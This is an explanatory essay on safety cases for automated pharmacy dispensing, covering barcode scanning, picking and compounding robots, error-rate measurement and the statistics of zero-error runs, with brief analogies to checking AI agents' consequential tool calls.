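# Safety cases for automated pharmacy dispensing and what they imply for AI agents

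## How medicines are dispensed and what a safety case is

Automated dispensing means using machines to store, pick, label, mix or release medicines, work that pharmacy staff once did by hand. Pharmacies bought the machines to work faster, fit more stock into less room and make fewer mistakes, and they added checks meant to catch a wrong drug before a patient takes it. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Both subjects are relevant to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software. An agent that can send an order or change a record needs, as a dispensary does, a way to stop a wrong action while it is still easy to stop.

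### One dose, from the order to the bedside

When a patient on an adult ward needs an antibiotic, a doctor enters an order giving the drug, dose, route and frequency, and the order goes to the hospital pharmacy. In the United States, CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare and sets the conditions for hospitals to take part in it, expects a pharmacist to review every order before the pharmacy dispenses the first dose, except in emergencies. The pharmacist checks whether the treatment suits the patient, whether it duplicates something the patient already takes, whether the dose and route are appropriate, and whether an allergy, another drug, a laboratory result or a disease is a reason not to give it. The pharmacist takes any doubts back to the prescriber, and someone records the outcome. This CMS guidance dates from 2015, and the list of changes in CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State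 Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) does not include the pharmacy sections.

Software now does part of this review. Under autoverification, the electronic health record approves certain orders by rule, before any pharmacist sees them. Schneider, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *ASHP National Survey of Pharmacy Practice in Hospital Settings*, found that 73.4% of US hospitals had this function, though only about a fifth of the 1,497 pharmacy directors they approached replied. The rules are fairly crude. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) always autoverifies imaging contrast, infant formula and selected stock in the emergency and recovery areas. In its adult and psychiatric hospitals, a pharmacist reviews an order if it triggers a high-importance warning, if the drug's record is flagged, or if the drug is on a list that includes systemic antibiotics. A pharmacist would therefore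 review the antibiotic in this example, though in an emergency department the same order might skip that step. *Impact of restricting medication auto-verification on patient safety in the emergency department* describes a Portland hospital that at first required pharmacist review of emergency department orders only for a short list of high-risk drugs, so most orders skipped it, and later tightened the rule.

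Once the order has passed, someone turns it into a labelled package. James, Barlow and colleagues (2009), in *Incidence, type and causes of dispensing errors*, divide this work into generating the label, selecting the stock, assembling and labelling the medicine, a self-check, and a final accuracy check before the medicine goes out.

Machines can do much of this work. A scanner reads the barcode on a pack and compares it with the product on the order. A picking robot stores packs and, when the label software sends a request, delivers the right one by belt or chute. Some models also apply the label. A compounding robot measures and mixes ingredients into a finished dose, such as a syringe or an infusion bag. A dispensing cabinet is a computer-controlled drug cupboard on the ward that opens for approved orders and records each withdrawal. For the antibiotic, robots can do the picking, the mixing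 and sometimes the labelling, and a scanner can make many of the comparisons in the final check. In the survey by Schneider and colleagues, 73.6% of hospitals used machine-readable codes to verify doses in the pharmacy.

In a hospital that uses ward cabinets, the antibiotic is probably already on the ward when the doctor orders it. Pharmacy staff checked it as stock, with no particular patient in mind, and a nurse takes it out for the patient. Drug Store News, reporting on the same survey, says 22% of hospitals kept most of their stock near the patient in 2002 and 86% did in 2023. According to Becker's Hospital Review, nearly 12% still rely mainly on staff filling individual doses in a central pharmacy, and 2% on a central robot. James and colleagues point out that ward cabinets are electronic storage and perform none of the usual dispensing stages. Their review, the largest of dispensing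 errors up to 2009, leaves out cabinet errors, so it doesn't cover what has since become the main way of getting drugs to American inpatients.

At the bedside, before giving a dose that cannot be taken back, the nurse confirms who the patient is and that the drug, dose and route are correct. CMS tells its inspectors to watch this step, including whether the nurse stays until the patient has swallowed a tablet. A scanner can also help by matching the codes on the drug and the patient's wristband to the order.

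### The right product and the right order

The checks along this route test whether the product is the one the prescriber ordered and whether the order was right for this patient. These are usually called identity and appropriateness.

A medicine can match the prescription and still be wrong for the patient. If a doctor orders penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it, the robot can fetch the correct box, the scanner can confirm it, and the label can be correct, but the patient still gets a drug that could kill them. A technician can also pick the wrong strength when the order is right. British practice uses separate checks for these two kinds of error. Skills for Health's *Undertake the final accuracy check of dispensed medicines and products* (2016) places the accuracy check after a clinical check, just before release.

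Machines verify a medicine's identity well because they only have to check whether two codes match. Whether an order is appropriate depends on facts about the patient, some of which may be missing from the record, and on a judgement about what those facts mean. Autoverification rules don't really settle whether an order is appropriate, because they only sort orders by how likely a pharmacist is to object and let through those where an objection seems unlikely or where waiting would do more harm.

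An identity check also depends on what the product is compared with. A picking robot takes its instructions from the label software, so if someone selects the wrong strength on the screen, the robot fetches the wrong strength and the label matches the box. James and colleagues found that labelling errors are common with automated systems and can lead to the wrong drug being dispensed. They also list filling from the label instead of the prescription among the mistakes staff described. A final check that compares the box only with the label will miss both kinds of error, so it has to compare the box with the prescription.

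Researchers have not settled on one definition of a dispensing error. Most studies count differences between what the prescriber ordered and what the pharmacy supplied, whether in drug, strength, form, quantity or label. James and colleagues found only a few that also counted mistakes in screening prescriptions for clinical safety. Under the narrower definition, the penicillin case is not an error, and a pharmacy could fill dangerous prescriptions and still have a dispensing error rate of zero.

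### Why the counts disagree

A hospital can measure how often its pharmacy gets the product wrong in three ways. In direct observation, a researcher watches the work or rechecks the filled items. Incident reports are forms that staff fill in when something goes wrong. Near-miss logs record errors that a check caught before the medicine left the pharmacy. These methods give very different numbers, even for the same work.

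The cleanest comparison between observed and reported dispensing errors comes from a small study of one mail-service pharmacy. Over five days, observers found 16 errors in 3,337 prescriptions, while incident forms recorded none. James and colleagues, who report the study, warn against generalising from it, partly because it is unclear how easily the pharmacy's customers could get a form.

A larger study supports the same conclusion, although it concerns nurses giving drugs rather than pharmacies supplying them. In 2002, Flynn and colleagues had nurses and pharmacy technicians use three methods to look for errors in the same 2,556 doses at 36 hospitals and nursing facilities in Colorado and Georgia. Pharmacists confirmed 457 errors. Observers caught 300 of them, or about two thirds, people reading the patients' charts caught 17, and one appeared in an incident report. Observation cost $4.82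 a dose and chart review $0.63, which partly explains why hospitals don't routinely use observation.

Chart review is much better at finding injuries than errors, presumably because staff record an injury in the patient's notes but not a wrong tablet that did no harm. In a 1998 comparison by Jha and colleagues, which the National Academies cite, chart review found 65% of 617 adverse drug events, computerised surveillance 45% and voluntary reports 4%. Voluntary reporting also finds the fewest errors.

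Observation can also raise the measured error rate. *Systematic review of the health and societal effects of medication organisation devices* describes a study of staff filling compartmented pill boxes, in which 44.7% of boxes had errors when researchers watched and 5.7% when staff reported their own errors. Under-reporting surely explains some of the gap, but staff may also have made more mistakes than usual while being watched, and the researchers defined errors more strictly.

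Near-miss counts are the hardest to interpret. *The road to safer dispensing* reports that the final check at one Australian hospital in 2023 logged 106 errors in 38,781 items, or 0.27%. Wrong instructions were the most common error. The count includes only errors that the checker noticed and someone recorded. It would have been lower if the checker had missed more errors or if the dispensing team had made fewer, and the log alone can't distinguish between the two.

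A similar problem affects the reassuring statistic that pharmacists in the community pharmacies of England and Wales catch 85% of dispensing errors before the patient gets the medicine. James and colleagues quote it alongside an estimate of 134,341 errors a year. Community and hospital pharmacies there dispense roughly 900 million medicines annually, so the estimate implies an error rate of about 0.015%, which is so low that most errors have probably gone uncounted. Errors that nobody notices are missing from both the total and the 15% that reached patients.

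Studies also calculate error rates differently, dividing by items, doses or patients. James and colleagues counted 21 definitions across their 60 papers, and only eight of the 45 that gave an error rate clearly explained how they had calculated it. One Brazilian hospital's 82% error rate counts a prescription as wrong if any part of it is wrong, and more than half of the errors were drugs the pharmacy had failed to supply. The highest American hospital figure, 18%, comes from an experiment in which researchers planted errors and asked nurses to find them (the figure for pharmacists was 12%). It measures how well people check for errors, so it shouldn't be compared with the error rate of a working pharmacy.

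The best recent summary is *Dispensing error rates in pharmacy* (2024), a meta-analysis of 62 studies published since 2010, 44 of them in hospitals. Error rates ranged from 0 to 33.3%, with a pooled rate of 1.6% (95% confidence interval 1.2% to 2.1%). An earlier and smaller review, *A systematic review of the nature of dispensing errors in hospital pharmacies*, found a similar range, from 0.015% to 33.5%.

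The 1.6% average can't serve as the human baseline for showing that a machine is safer than the people it replaces. The meta-analysis reports an I² statistic of 100%, which suggests that practically all the variation between studies came from real differences between them rather than chance. The studies were therefore measuring different things, and their average doesn't describe any actual pharmacy. A fair comparison requires counting errors by both the machine and the people in the same place, by the same method and with the same definition of an error.

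### Claim, argument and evidence

Numbers like these go into a safety case, which has three parts. The claim states what is safe, for what use and where. The evidence supports the claim and can include test results, failure records and design analyses. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim, and it is the part people are most tempted to skip.

Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, work through a compact example. An imaginary robot, steered partly by machine learning, surveys a pond that holds nuclear waste. One hazard is that it hits the pond wall or the waste. The claim is that the robot is adequately safe for this job. The argument is that whiskers around the hull will touch any obstacle first, trip a switch and cut power to the propellers, whatever the steering software is doing at the time.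 The evidence would be reliability data for the switches and relays, along with records of how engineers built and tested them. (The robot doesn't exist, so parts of the case are placeholders.)

The safety argument does not depend on machine learning, because Anderson and Dennis thought it infeasible in 2023 to rest a safety claim on the robot's image classifier. They rested it instead on the whiskers, which are simple and separate from the classifier. The whiskers can only stop the robot, whereas a more sophisticated system might steer around the obstacle. Anderson and Dennis also outline such a system, with rules that engineers could verify mathematically, but judged that the tools were not ready. They want the safety feature to act rarely, because an operator whose robot keeps stopping may learn to ignore the feature or switch it off.

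A safety case also holds only for the setting it describes. Anderson and Dennis insist that analyzing a robot without its particular task and site is not sufficient, and the same is true in a dispensary. Suppose a hospital claims that its picking robot rarely sends out the wrong drug, and offers a year of blank incident forms as evidence. The claim may be true, but the mail-service pharmacy's forms were also blank, and its parcels contained 16 errors. The hospital would struggle to show that blank forms mean the robot picked the correct boxes.

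### Agents, tool calls and consequential actions

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an AI agent when developers connect it to other software and let it carry out tasks there. Each request it sends to that software is a tool call, which gives the name of a function and the details to fill in, such as "send order" with a patient, a drug and a dose. The software runs the request and returns a result, and the model uses the result to select its next step. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

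Most tool calls are harmless. An agent asked to handle a repeat prescription might look up the patient, read the allergy list, draft an order and send it. The first two calls change nothing, and anyone can delete a draft. Sending the order is different, because a pharmacy will act on it and a patient may take the medicine. An action is consequential to the extent that it is hard to reverse and affects people other than the one who asked for it. How hard it is to reverse depends on timing. A pharmacy can cancel an unfilled order in seconds, but cancelling takes some trouble once the package is on the ward and is impossible after the patient has taken the dose.

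The pharmacist's two questions apply almost unchanged to a tool call. Does the call match what the user asked for, and was it the right thing to do given everything else in the record? Software can often answer the first by comparing fields, as a scanner compares codes, if the user's request was specific enough. The second needs judgement, and with an agent there may be very little time for it. A hospital dose takes minutes or hours to reach the patient and several people handle it on the way, whereas a tool call can finish in under a second, and the agent may have made three more calls that depend on it before anyone looks.

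## Barcode scanning in a Boston hospital pharmacy

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston started scanning barcodes in its pharmacy at the end of 2003. Before that, Cina, Gandhi and colleagues spent seven months observing the old process, in which technicians picked medicines by eye and a pharmacist looked over the result. The results of the study are in *Hospital pharmacy medication dispensing is highly accurate, but still inadequate*, a summary from AHRQ, the US federal agency that helped pay for it.

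### Errors before scanning

Technicians filled 140,755 doses and got 5,075 (3.6%) of them wrong. Pharmacists checking the doses caught 4,016 (79%) of those errors and missed 1,059. Without the researchers there, 0.75% of all doses would have left the pharmacy with an undetected error.

A panel of physicians judged that 249 of the 1,059 wrong doses (23.5%) could have harmed a patient, which makes them potential adverse drug events. The panel rated 70 of the 249 as serious and 2 as life-threatening. There was one potentially harmful miss for every 565 doses filled. In 92% of the 249, the drug, strength or dosage form was wrong, which comparing codes should catch.

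The pharmacy dispensed about 5.9 million doses a year. At the observed rates, including one potentially harmful error in every 565 doses, it would have sent out roughly 120 wrong doses a day, 29 of them potentially harmful. *Medication Dispensing Errors and Potential Adverse Drug Events* (Poon, Cina and colleagues, 2006) cites older research in which nurses caught about a third of dispensing errors before giving the drug. At that rate, some 80 wrong doses a day would still reach patients. These estimates are rough, partly because they apply the error rate from the observed doses to nights and weekends as well.

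The 79% figure is more informative than a near-miss log because the researchers also counted the errors pharmacists missed. It may slightly overstate how many errors pharmacists catch, since observers can overlook errors too and people tend to check more carefully when watched. Even so, trained professionals who were specifically checking for errors missed about one in five. Repetitive refills for the ward cabinets made up two thirds of the doses, and technicians got 4.2% of them wrong. Their error rate was higher, at 6%, when they filled carts with different and less familiar drugs for each patient.

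### How the interlock works

The barcode on each package identifies the product, including its strength and form. When a technician scans it, the software looks up the code in the pharmacy's drug file and checks that the product matches the order. If it doesn't, the technician can't continue until someone scans the right product. This makes the scanner an interlock, a mechanism that blocks the next step until a condition is met.

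Some scanners warn of a possible error but don't block it. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008), a review of error reports from that state's hospitals, notes that bedside alerts generally don't stop a nurse from continuing, and that a single keystroke may dismiss one. Staff can also learn to distrust the alerts. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices describes a pharmacist who overrode a correct alert because earlier ones had often meant only that a code was missing from the system. The pharmacist sent out tablets of three times the prescribed strength.

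Even a scanner that blocks the next step works only if the label matches what is inside the package, the order on the computer is the one the prescriber intended, and staff scan the item that the patient will actually get. Software that compares an AI agent's tool call with a user's request depends on similar conditions. The Brigham study mostly illustrates the third condition.

### One dose of a batch, or every dose

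Many single doses came from the manufacturer without a barcode, so the Brigham built a repackaging centre to put one on every pill, vial and ampoule. Poon and colleagues compared 115,164 doses from before the change with 253,984 from the following May to September. The earlier set is probably the one Cina and colleagues used, minus the controlled drugs, since the methods and the length of the period match. In both periods a research pharmacist inspected doses that the pharmacy's pharmacist had already passed, so the errors they counted had got through every check in the pharmacy.

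The study's main measure was "target errors", which a barcode should catch: a wrong drug, strength or form, or an expired medicine. These fell by 85%, from 0.37% of doses to 0.06%. The total error rate fell by only 36%, from 0.88% to 0.57%. Subtracting the target errors leaves a rate of 0.51% in both periods for other errors, such as wrong quantities and missing warning labels. This is fairly good evidence that the new system caused the improvement. If staff had become more careful, because researchers were watching or for some other reason, the other errors should have fallen too.

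The pharmacy set up scanning in three ways, depending on how it stored the medicine. The table shows the change for each setup, compared with similar medicines before the conversion.

| Process | Stocking and picking | Scanning when filling | Target errors | Target errors that could cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day fill: less common drugs for individual patients | By hand, on open shelves | Every dose | Down 96% | Down 97% |
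| Carousel: compact, common drugs for ward cabinets | Staff scan one dose per batch when loading; the machine directs them to the right compartment | One dose per batch | Down 93% | Down 86% |
| Alternate zone: bulky or refrigerated common drugs | By hand, on open shelves | One dose per batch | Down 60% | Up 2.4-fold |

The two processes that used open shelves give the cleanest comparison. In the one where staff scanned every dose, potentially harmful errors fell from 0.35% of doses to 0.010%, or about one in 10,000. In the other, where staff scanned one dose per batch, these errors rose from 0.068% to 0.16%.

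Scanning one vial from a batch of twenty identifies the other nineteen only if all twenty are the same. Nothing ensured this on the open shelves, which staff stocked without scanning. A wrong product could sit among the right ones, and a technician could pick up both and happen to scan a right one. Some technicians also handled several medicines at once and mixed them up after the scan. Scanning every dose catches wrong products taken from the shelf.

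The paper's abstract lists the carousel among the configurations in which staff scanned every dose, but according to the methods section they scanned only one dose per batch, as in the alternate zone. The carousel still did well, presumably because the scan at loading and the machine's directions kept most stray products out of the batch. So a pharmacy can rely on a sample if it has good reason to think the batch is uniform, but otherwise it has to scan each item.

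Errors in the alternate zone fell by 60%, but the dangerous ones more than doubled. Expired medicines probably explain part of the difference. Scanning eliminated expired-medicine errors across the pharmacy, but the physicians had never counted these as potentially harmful. Meanwhile, new errors involving the wrong drug or strength appeared in the alternate zone. All 13 life-threatening errors found after the conversion occurred there and involved high-risk intravenous drugs such as heparin, a blood thinner. Poon and colleagues blame overreliance on the technology. A pharmacist still inspected the doses by eye, but may have looked less closely at a batch that had already passed a scan.

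The size of the increase is less certain than it looks. The researchers counted doses, and when a technician picks the wrong product for a whole batch, every dose in it is wrong. A few bad batches could account for much of the rise, but the statistical test treats each dose as independent. But the explanation for how wrong doses got through doesn't depend on the exact figure.

Some errors that scanning cannot detect also became more common. In the two-day process, labelling errors rose by 165%, mostly because staff left off refrigeration labels. In the alternate zone, staff failed to put warnings on bags of potassium chloride that were too concentrated for a small vein, and potentially harmful errors that scanning cannot detect rose 13.5-fold. The pharmacy reorganised its storage and workflow when it introduced scanning, so the study can't show which change was responsible.

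The hospital used the results to fix the alternate zone. It disabled a paste function that technicians had used to enter codes they couldn't scan, limited each technician to one order per trip to the shelves, and asked the software vendor to require a scan of every dose. Poon and colleagues believed these changes made the process more reliable, but they had not measured the effect. Their results come from weekday day shifts at one hospital and leave out controlled drugs, where errors were already less common.

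### Wrong labels

A scanner reads only the label, so if someone puts the barcode for one drug on a container of another, the scan will confirm the wrong drug as correct.

According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, mislabelling was the most common cause of barcode-related errors in a review of reports to MEDMARX, a national database of voluntary hospital error reports. Of 128 labelling errors, 65 came from attaching one product's barcode to a different product, and 29 from attaching a barcode to the wrong strength of the right drug. These counts can't show how often such errors happen, and they probably leave out many of the worst cases, since a mislabelled dose that scans correctly gives nobody a reason to file a report.

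In one Pennsylvania case, a patient was due to have hydrogen peroxide applied to her face. The pharmacy sent a bottle of magnesium citrate, a laxative, with a hydrogen peroxide label partly covering the original one. Scanning would not have caught the error, because staff scanned the pharmacy's label. In another case, the pharmacy prepared vancomycin, an antibiotic, for a newborn at the wrong concentration. The syringe's label showed the ordered dose and scanned as correct. The pharmacy discovered the mistake itself and retrieved the doses.

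A second scanner does little to catch a wrong label, because if the pharmacy and the nurse scan the same label, both scans will pass. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats two safeguards that were supposed to be independent. A person who reads the manufacturer's label or notices that the tablets look odd has a better chance of catching the error. The Brigham kept its pharmacist's visual inspection after it brought in scanning, but not every hospital keeps a second person. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, pharmacists at a children's hospital said that scanning saved time, for example by replacing a colleague's manual double check. Giving up that check to save time is reasonable only if the labels are reliable.

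A better remedy is to scan the medicine while it is still in the manufacturer's container, before anyone relabels it. Denny, Blee and Spangler (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of implementing an electronic barcode and image capture workflow*, studied an academic medical centre that added scanning and photographs where staff repackage oral liquids into syringes. Wrong-drug errors fell from 160 in 108,611 doses to 5 in 63,684, or from about 1.5 per thousand to less than 0.1. An improvement at this stage matters more than the same improvement later, because later scans can't catch a wrong drug under a correct-looking label. Wrong-label errors didn't change significantly, but there were few to begin with (12 before and 5 after, calculated by subtracting the other categories). These counts include only errors that a pharmacist found during verification, and if the Brigham's 79% detection rate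 is any guide, pharmacists missed others.

Some labels are wrong before they reach the hospital. *Otsuka ICU Medical LLC Issues Voluntary Nationwide Recall of 0.9% Sodium Chloride* (2026), a notice the US Food and Drug Administration published in September, concerns one lot of saline that the manufacturer may have mixed up with potassium chloride. Potassium chloride can stop the heart if a nurse gives it too fast. A pharmacy that relies on the manufacturer's barcode has no second code to compare it with.

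### Wrong orders and unscanned items

Scanning fails in much the same way when the order in the computer is wrong. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a patient whose doctor had ordered lamotrigine, which treats epilepsy. The pharmacy entered lamivudine, an HIV drug, at the same dose, and a nurse verified the entry. The ward's dispensing cabinet and the bedside scanner accepted lamivudine because it matched the order. A doctor noticed the error while reviewing the patient's medication list.

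Pharmacies outside hospitals also have the Brigham's batch problem. ISMP's *Scan bar codes to catch and prevent product selection errors* describes a patient who received several bottles of lamotrigine, some of which held 300 mg tablets instead of the 200 mg she should have received. She noticed the difference herself. ISMP advises pharmacies to scan every bottle used for a prescription. In *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, Nebraska pharmacists reported similar lapses, such as scanning one stock bottle and then filling from the one behind it.

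On a ward, a nurse can make an error even in the few seconds between the scan and the dose. One Pennsylvania nurse correctly scanned a patient and a syringe of sodium bicarbonate, then picked up a syringe of morphine and injected it. Another scanned a 1 mg tablet for a 0.5 mg dose and forgot to break it in half. The scan identified the tablet correctly but could not check how much of it the patient would swallow.

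### Scanning at the bedside

A pharmacy scanner can't stop a nurse from giving the right drug to the wrong patient, so hospitals also scan drugs and wristbands at the bedside. Poon's group studied bedside scanning in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010). Nurses made errors other than wrong timing in 11.5% of observed doses on wards without scanning and 6.8% on wards with it. The rate of potential adverse drug events unrelated to timing fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. The improvement is smaller than the best results in the pharmacy, but nurses can also make errors that scanning doesn't detect, such as injecting a drug too fast.

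In a more recent Dutch study, *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*, Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues (2021) observed nurses on six wards in Rotterdam without telling them exactly what the study was about. The share of doses with an error fell from 19.5% to 15.8%, while potentially harmful errors fell much more, from 3.0% (44 errors) to 0.3% (5 errors). Scanning may explain only part of the improvement, because the hospital started packing single doses by machine at the same time and nurses scanned only 55.9% of the medicines. They scanned just 13.6% of the wristbands, so scanning surely did little to prevent mix-ups between patients.

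*Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) summarises four systematic reviews, which suggest that bedside scanning may reduce errors in drug, dose, patient and route but does little to prevent timing errors. Results vary considerably, and most of the studies are American. American hospitals usually supply medicines as single packaged doses, each of which can carry its own barcode. British wards mostly keep medicines in the manufacturer's original packs, and some patients bring their own from home, which may have a different manufacturer and barcode. A scanning system that works well in Boston could therefore raise more false alarms in London, or be unusable for individual tablets that have no barcode.

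## Robots that pick, pack and mix medicines

At the Brigham, technicians picked the doses and scanners checked them. A picking robot takes over the picking as well, so nobody can reach for the wrong vial. But people still load the machine, and one loading mistake can send out the same wrong drug many times.

### How a robot keeps track of its stock

In a robot that stores whole packs, a scanner reads the manufacturer's barcode on each incoming pack, an arm puts the pack on a shelf, and the software records its position. When an order arrives, the arm takes whatever is at the recorded position. Some robots scan the pack again on the way out, which catches misplaced packs.

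Omnicell says its XR2 hospital robot works from manufacturers' barcodes on vials, blister cards, cups and syringes. *Robotic Pharmacy Implementation and Outcomes in Saudi Arabia* attributes a low error rate partly to scanning those barcodes at both loading and picking. Staff there could not attach the wrong barcode to a medicine because they did not add any themselves.

Unit-dose robots seal each tablet or vial in its own small package, print a new barcode on it, and later gather the packages for each patient. Hänninen, Ahtiainen and colleagues point out in *Automated unit dose dispensing systems producing individually packaged and labelled drugs* that these packages look alike, which makes scanning them more important. But every later scan, in the pharmacy or on the ward, reads the barcode the robot printed, so it can't reveal that someone loaded the wrong tablets.

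### Where a person can put the wrong drug in

The Nebraska Medical Center's unit-dose robot takes its stock from containers called pillboxes. According to UNMC's *Pharmacy robot in use at The Nebraska Medical Center*, a pharmacist verifies each filled pillbox, and nobody then touches the doses until a nurse gives them to a patient. This removes many chances to mix up drugs. But a pillbox can hold a three-month supply, so a pharmacist who misses one wrongly filled pillbox could affect far more patients than a Brigham technician who picked one wrong batch.

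Robots that store whole packs have weak points too. A worker can return an opened box with the wrong strip of tablets inside, or choose the wrong product from a list when a barcode won't scan.

Some machines depend even more on what a person enters. *Robots automate behind-the-scenes pharmacy work, ease pharmacists' burden* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a robot in a Beijing hospital that mixes intravenous drugs. A pharmacist fills its drawers with vials and infusion bags and logs the name and quantity of each item, and a chip passes this information to the robot. If she logs one drug and loads another, the robot will mix the wrong one unless a separate check catches the mistake.

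Connecting a robot directly to the prescribing system removes the risk that someone selects the wrong strength while making the label. Beard and Smith (2013), in *Integrated electronic prescribing and robotic dispensing*, studied a 1,000-bed hospital that did this with two robots in 2009. The hospital saved more staff time than planned and £500,000 more on stock. On safety, Beard and Smith found only that overall error rates did not get worse. A direct connection can't help if the doctor changes the order after the robot has packed the doses. Hänninen and colleagues recommend packing at least once a day from an up-to-date medication list.

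### Error rates before and after automation

*Evaluating the impact of an automated drug retrieval cabinet and robotic dispensing* (2024) followed a large hospital pharmacy from August 2021 to October 2022. The pharmacy first added a carousel, as the Brigham had, and then an XR2, which replaced an older robot that filled patients' carts. The XR2 took over nearly 71% of the work and made no filling errors. Across the whole pharmacy, the rate of filling errors that staff caught stayed at 0.5% with the carousel and fell to 0.41% with the XR2.

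That is a small improvement, given that the robot did most of the work without an error. If the percentages all refer to the same workload, the other 29% of orders must have had an error rate of about 1.4%, nearly three times the pharmacy's earlier average. Perhaps the robot handled the easy items and people handled the bulky and unfamiliar ones. If the older robot also rarely made errors, it may have been lowering the earlier average too. In both cases, the XR2's error rate is a poor guide to the pharmacy's overall rate.

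In a much larger study from Taiwan, *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) counted the dispensing errors that staff reported at a 2,202-bed hospital over seven years. The study involved no picking robot. The hospital added dispensing cabinets, then barcode checks, then drawers that stay locked until someone scans a label for the drug inside.

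| Stage | Medication orders | Reported errors | Errors per million orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new equipment | 15.4 million | 968 | 63 |
| Cabinets | 10.7 million | 406 | 38 |
| Barcode checks added | 44.2 million | 1,556 | 35 |
| Locking drawers added | 56.3 million | 773 | 14 |

Reported errors fell by 78% overall. Adding barcode checks made no statistically significant difference, but the rate fell by more than half after the hospital added interlocked drawers, which light up the right drawer and keep the others shut.

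The reported rates are hard to believe. Even before the new equipment, the hospital's rate was about 1/250 of the 1.6% average in the 2024 meta-analysis. Across 127 million orders, the reports include only four errors that reached a patient. Staff surely left most errors unreported. Yu and colleagues also put at least 97% of the reports in a category meant for circumstances that could cause an error, so it's unclear how many were actual errors. The downward trend is more credible, if staff were as willing to file reports in 2023 as in 2017.

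Two robots feeding nine dispensing desks in Riyadh gave better results than the XR2 hospital achieved overall. Al Nemari and Waterson (2022), in *The Introduction of Robotics to an Outpatient Dispensing and Medication Management Process*, report that dispensing errors fell from 1.00% to 0.24%, and incomplete prescriptions from 3.0% to 1.83%. Waterson works for Becton Dickinson, which sells pharmacy equipment. The Riyadh hospital reorganised its pharmacists' work at the same time, so the robots may not account for all of the improvement.

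Hänninen and colleagues, who wrote the unit-dose review, work instead for Finnish hospitals and the University of Helsinki. They screened 664 publications and found only eight studies that met their criteria, three of which they graded as low or very low quality. Two of the eight measured the robots' dispensing errors and found rates of at most 0.5%, but neither compared the robot with people doing the same job. The XR2 hospital also had a 0.5% error rate before it bought its new machines, though the studies probably defined errors differently.

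The review has stronger evidence about mistakes at the bedside. In two studies, errors in giving medicines fell by 53% and 57% when a robot packed each patient's doses, compared with wards where nurses picked from the manufacturer's packs. One of the two studies counted clinical errors separately from procedural ones. Clinical errors fell by 94%, and none occurred when nurses used the bedside scanner correctly. The hospitals combined their robots with electronic prescribing and often with bedside scanning, so Hänninen and colleagues couldn't isolate the robot's contribution. They also list new risks, including fading ink on the packages and equipment outages.

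### What zero errors can prove

A record of zero errors is stronger evidence of a low error rate the more items someone has checked. If a robot gets each item wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it gets n items all right is (1 − p)ⁿ.

A robot with a high error rate is unlikely to handle many items without an error. After a run of n items with no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate p is the rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

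In the XR2 study, people filled 864 orders from shelves and 348 from the carousel. If these were the remaining 29%, the robot filled about 2,970. Dividing 3 by 2,970 gives an upper bound on its error rate of about 0.1%, or one in 1,000. The result is therefore consistent with the XR2 never making a mistake or making one in every thousand orders. The actual number of orders may be larger, because a fall from 0.5% to 0.41% would hardly be statistically significant in samples of a few thousand. A larger number would lower the upper bound.

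When UCSF (2011) announced its new robotic pharmacy, it said the system had prepared 350,000 doses without an error. That gives an upper bound of about nine errors per million doses. *Risk Mitigation*, a page from Capsa Healthcare, which sells pharmacy automation, claims a much lower rate: less than one error in a million. To support that claim, someone would have to check three million prescriptions and find no errors. If they found one, they would need to check about 4.7 million in total.

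Capsa Healthcare also says its RoboPharma systems fill more than a million orders a day worldwide, so they would produce the three million prescriptions needed within three days. Checking them would be harder, because at ten seconds each it would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of one person's working time.

The upper bound also depends on how many errors the checker notices. The Brigham's pharmacists caught 79% of errors. If the people checking the XR2's orders caught the same share, the upper bound would rise from about one in 1,000 to one in 780. If a checker catches a share c of the errors, the bound is 3/(c × n).

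A bigger problem is that robot errors may come in clusters. Suppose each load of stock at UCSF supplied 500 doses (an invented figure). The 350,000 doses would then come from only 700 loads, and 700 loads without an error would rule out only loading error rates above 0.43%, or about one load in 230. Each bad load could lead to 500 wrong doses. To measure how often its staff load the wrong drug, a hospital should therefore count loads rather than doses.

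Hospitals may check fewer of a robot's picks once they trust it. According to Omnicell, Summa Health in Ohio found the XR2 robot's picks 100% accurate and cut the pharmacist's check from every item to a 10% sample. Another Omnicell customer uses the robot to fill about 3,000 doses a day. A pharmacist who checked 10% of those would take about 27 years to inspect three million doses.

Checking a 10% sample of doses misses nine out of ten isolated errors. It is more likely to catch a bad load, because the same error repeats across doses. Even then, an average of nine wrong doses would leave the pharmacy before the pharmacist inspected one, and she would still have to recognise the error.

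The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. If an agent completes 1,000 independent test tasks without a harmful action, its true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as 0.3%. That bound holds only for tasks similar to those in the test.

### Robots that mix intravenous drugs

Picking is correct if the right product comes out, but mixing can go wrong even with the right products. To prepare a typical infusion, a robot injects liquid into a vial of powdered drug, shakes it until the powder dissolves, draws up a set volume and injects it into a bag. If the syringe draws in air or some powder stays undissolved, the patient gets too little of the drug, and the error is hard to see because the liquid in the bag often looks like water whether or not the dose is right.

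A barcode scan can confirm the ingredients but can't detect these failures, so some robots also weigh the result. Suppose an order calls for 10 ml of a solution that weighs 1.05 g per ml, so the bag should gain 10.5 g. If the robot allows a 5% difference, it accepts a gain between about 10.0 g and 11.0 g. If 2 ml of the 10 ml in the syringe was air, the bag gains only 8.4 g and the robot rejects it.

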